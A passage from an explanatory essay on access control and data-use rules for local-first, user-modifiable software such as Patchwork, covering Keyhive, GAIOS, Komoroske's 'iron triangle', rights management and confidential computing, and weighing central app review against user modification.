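A second approach limits who can open each document. Most online services enforce these limits on their own server, which refuses requests from people without access. But Patchwork is *local-first*, meaning people keep working copies of the data on their own devices and can edit them offline. As Local-First Conf's *safe in the keyhive* (2025) explains, such data can travel between devices in many ways, so no single server can guard it.

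Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* describes a system in which the owner of some data can separately grant or withdraw the rights to synchronise, read, write and administer it. The right to synchronise is useful on its own because a server can pass on encrypted data without being able to read it.

Ink & Switch's *Dispatch* (2026) describes how permission checks worked in November 2025 in GAIOS, a platform derived from Patchwork for a British government research programme on safe AI. Each device signed its messages with a secret key that software couldn't copy off the device. A device that received a message about a document checked whether the sender had the necessary right to that document. The developers were still adding end-to-end encryption then.

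They were also still working on how to handle withdrawn permissions. Suppose Ana loses the right to edit a document on Tuesday, then on Wednesday produces an edit that appears to date from Monday. Her collaborators can't reject every old edit that arrives after Tuesday, because an offline device may deliver a genuine Monday edit two days late, and there is no central clock to show when each edit was made. Withdrawing Ana's right to read the document doesn't remove any copy she already has.

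Keyhive's checks would stop a stranger from fetching the receipts directly. They might not stop the stranger's converter, because they check who sent a message, and a tool that the user runs presumably acts in the user's name. GAIOS also gives the applications it hosts an interface for managing access. An editor can use it for a "share" button, but a malicious tool might try to use it to invite its author, so the platform would need to ask the user to confirm such invitations.

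The check would have to apply to each tool as well as each person. If the word counter received only one essay and no network access, it could do little harm to anyone's privacy, whatever its code contained. Spritely Institute's *Announcing Spritely Oaken* makes the same argument about code from strangers. A procedure that can only add one to a number can't leak that number, because it has no access to anything that opens a file or contacts another computer. A human reviewing the code, by contrast, might miss a harmful instruction that sits past the right-hand edge of the screen.

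This would suit many small tools, perhaps most of those in the essay. The converter is harder because it needs both the receipts and the network. One could split it so that a part without network access reads the receipt and passes on only a date and a currency code. Ink & Switch has already built something similar in Cambria, a prototype that translates a document live into whatever format a tool uses. A translation could include only those two fields, though the lab built Cambria for compatibility, not secrecy. Someone would also have to write the translation for each kind of document, and it shouldn't be the converter's author.

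### Rules that travel with the data

Alex Komoroske, who heads the software company Common Tools, argues for attaching the rules to the data itself. The argument in *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* (Komoroske, 2025) starts from an "iron triangle": a system can safely combine only two of sensitive data, network access and untrusted code. With all three, the code can read the data and send it anywhere. Today's systems still allow the combination when a user grants a permission, and the user then has to trust whoever controls the app, "now and forever".

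Komoroske blames this for the size of the largest technology companies. Moving data between apps takes effort, so people gradually put everything in the service that already has most of their data. AI assistants strengthen the habit because they work better with more context. Komoroske gives no measurements for this, and big companies have other advantages. But the argument gives a reason for wanting shared data that doesn't depend on the index card example. Separate stores protect privacy less than they seem to if they push people towards a single company that sees everything.

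Komoroske's proposal would attach rules to each piece of data about how it may be used, so that an untrusted tool could have all three corners of the triangle. Some of the essay's example rules would be much harder to enforce than others.

| Data | Proposed rule | What the system would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | Analyse them on the device but never transmit them | Block the photos and anything computed from them |
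| Calendar | Share only combined patterns that are provably anonymous | Define "anonymous", and account for what repeated answers reveal together |
| Emails | Allow reading but not forwarding | Follow every copy and summary, though a reader can still retype the text |

Businesses already use a limited form of this. Microsoft's rights management service encrypts a document and attaches a list of what each reader may do, such as edit, print or forward it. A reader's program has to get the key from the service, which checks who the reader is, so strangers can't read the file wherever it goes. Once a permitted reader opens it, only the program enforces a ban on printing or copying, and the reader can still photograph the screen.

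That design is a poor fit for malleable software. The design works because people open the documents in a few programs whose makers have agreed to enforce the rules. Users couldn't safely give the key to a word counter that an AI model had just written.

The closest working system for code like that is GAAP, which enforces the user's answers about who may receive each piece of data, no matter which program handles it. The user has to trust GAAP, its annotations, and the recipients. Once the currency server has a receipt, GAAP can't control what the server's operator does with it.

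Komoroske wants to cover that last step with *confidential computing*, in which a processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A currency server could show that it runs software that respects the receipt's rules by using remote attestation, the hardware's proof of which program is running.

This proof is useful but narrower than Komoroske suggests. It identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct or harmless, so somebody still has to examine it. A tool that changes every day would need a new examination every day, much as it would need a new approval under hash pinning. The proof therefore makes most sense for the layer underneath, which enforces the rules and can stay the same while the tools above it change. Users would have to trust that layer, the people who checked it and the maker of the processor.

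Shared documents raise another problem that Komoroske's examples don't cover. If five friends combine their calendars to plan a trip, one friend's strict rule would also apply to the plan and could stop the others from sending it to a hotel. In February 2026, Komoroske wrote that a "secure fabric" for personal data was still missing and that using a skill written by a stranger was fundamentally dangerous.

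### People who will never inspect a change

The case for sealed apps and central review is strongest for people who don't want to modify their software or manage its permissions. A reviewer at Apple or Google examines a program once on behalf of millions, and the company can remove it later. Users don't have to read code, compare branches or decide which documents a tool may open. Reviewers miss things, as they did with Cyberhaven's extension, but users would probably do no better, since even the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved agents' actions without looking closely.

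Litt and colleagues would reply that people mostly share tools with others they know. A tool for one department doesn't have to withstand everything that public software does, since its author works nearby and can fix it. The lab did something similar for its tenth anniversary, when it built a playground where friends could write code that drew animated letters. Ink & Switch's *A Peek At Patchwork Progress* describes how participants realised that the system blocked almost nothing and competed to break its guidelines, as the organisers had hoped.

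This kind of trust may not last once software becomes popular. OpenClaw's users also began by sharing skills among enthusiasts, and malicious ones appeared within weeks. Knowing the author also doesn't protect everyone a change affects. The essay describes approvingly a neurosurgeon who worked with an analyst to redesign a department's medical records screen, which made the doctors much happier with it. But the records belong to patients, who had no say in the change and would suffer if the new screen leaked their data.

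Apps that users cannot modify also harm people. In *‘We are adults and deserve control of our phones’*, Kollnig, Datta and colleagues note that many mobile apps serve commercial aims at the expense of their users' privacy, safety and well-being. People often depend on these apps and have to accept the design as it is. A modification that removes tracking or an endless feed protects them, and a rule against all modifications would take that protection away.

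The two sides disagree less about small changes than their general statements suggest. Even a cautious user could run a stranger's tool without review if it only rearranges a screen or counts words, has no network access, and can write only to a branch. The hotel-tax converter handles private receipts and contacts a server, so someone competent should review it first. Patchwork's users would need to tell these two kinds of tool apart before clicking a link, and a tool's next edit can change which kind it is.
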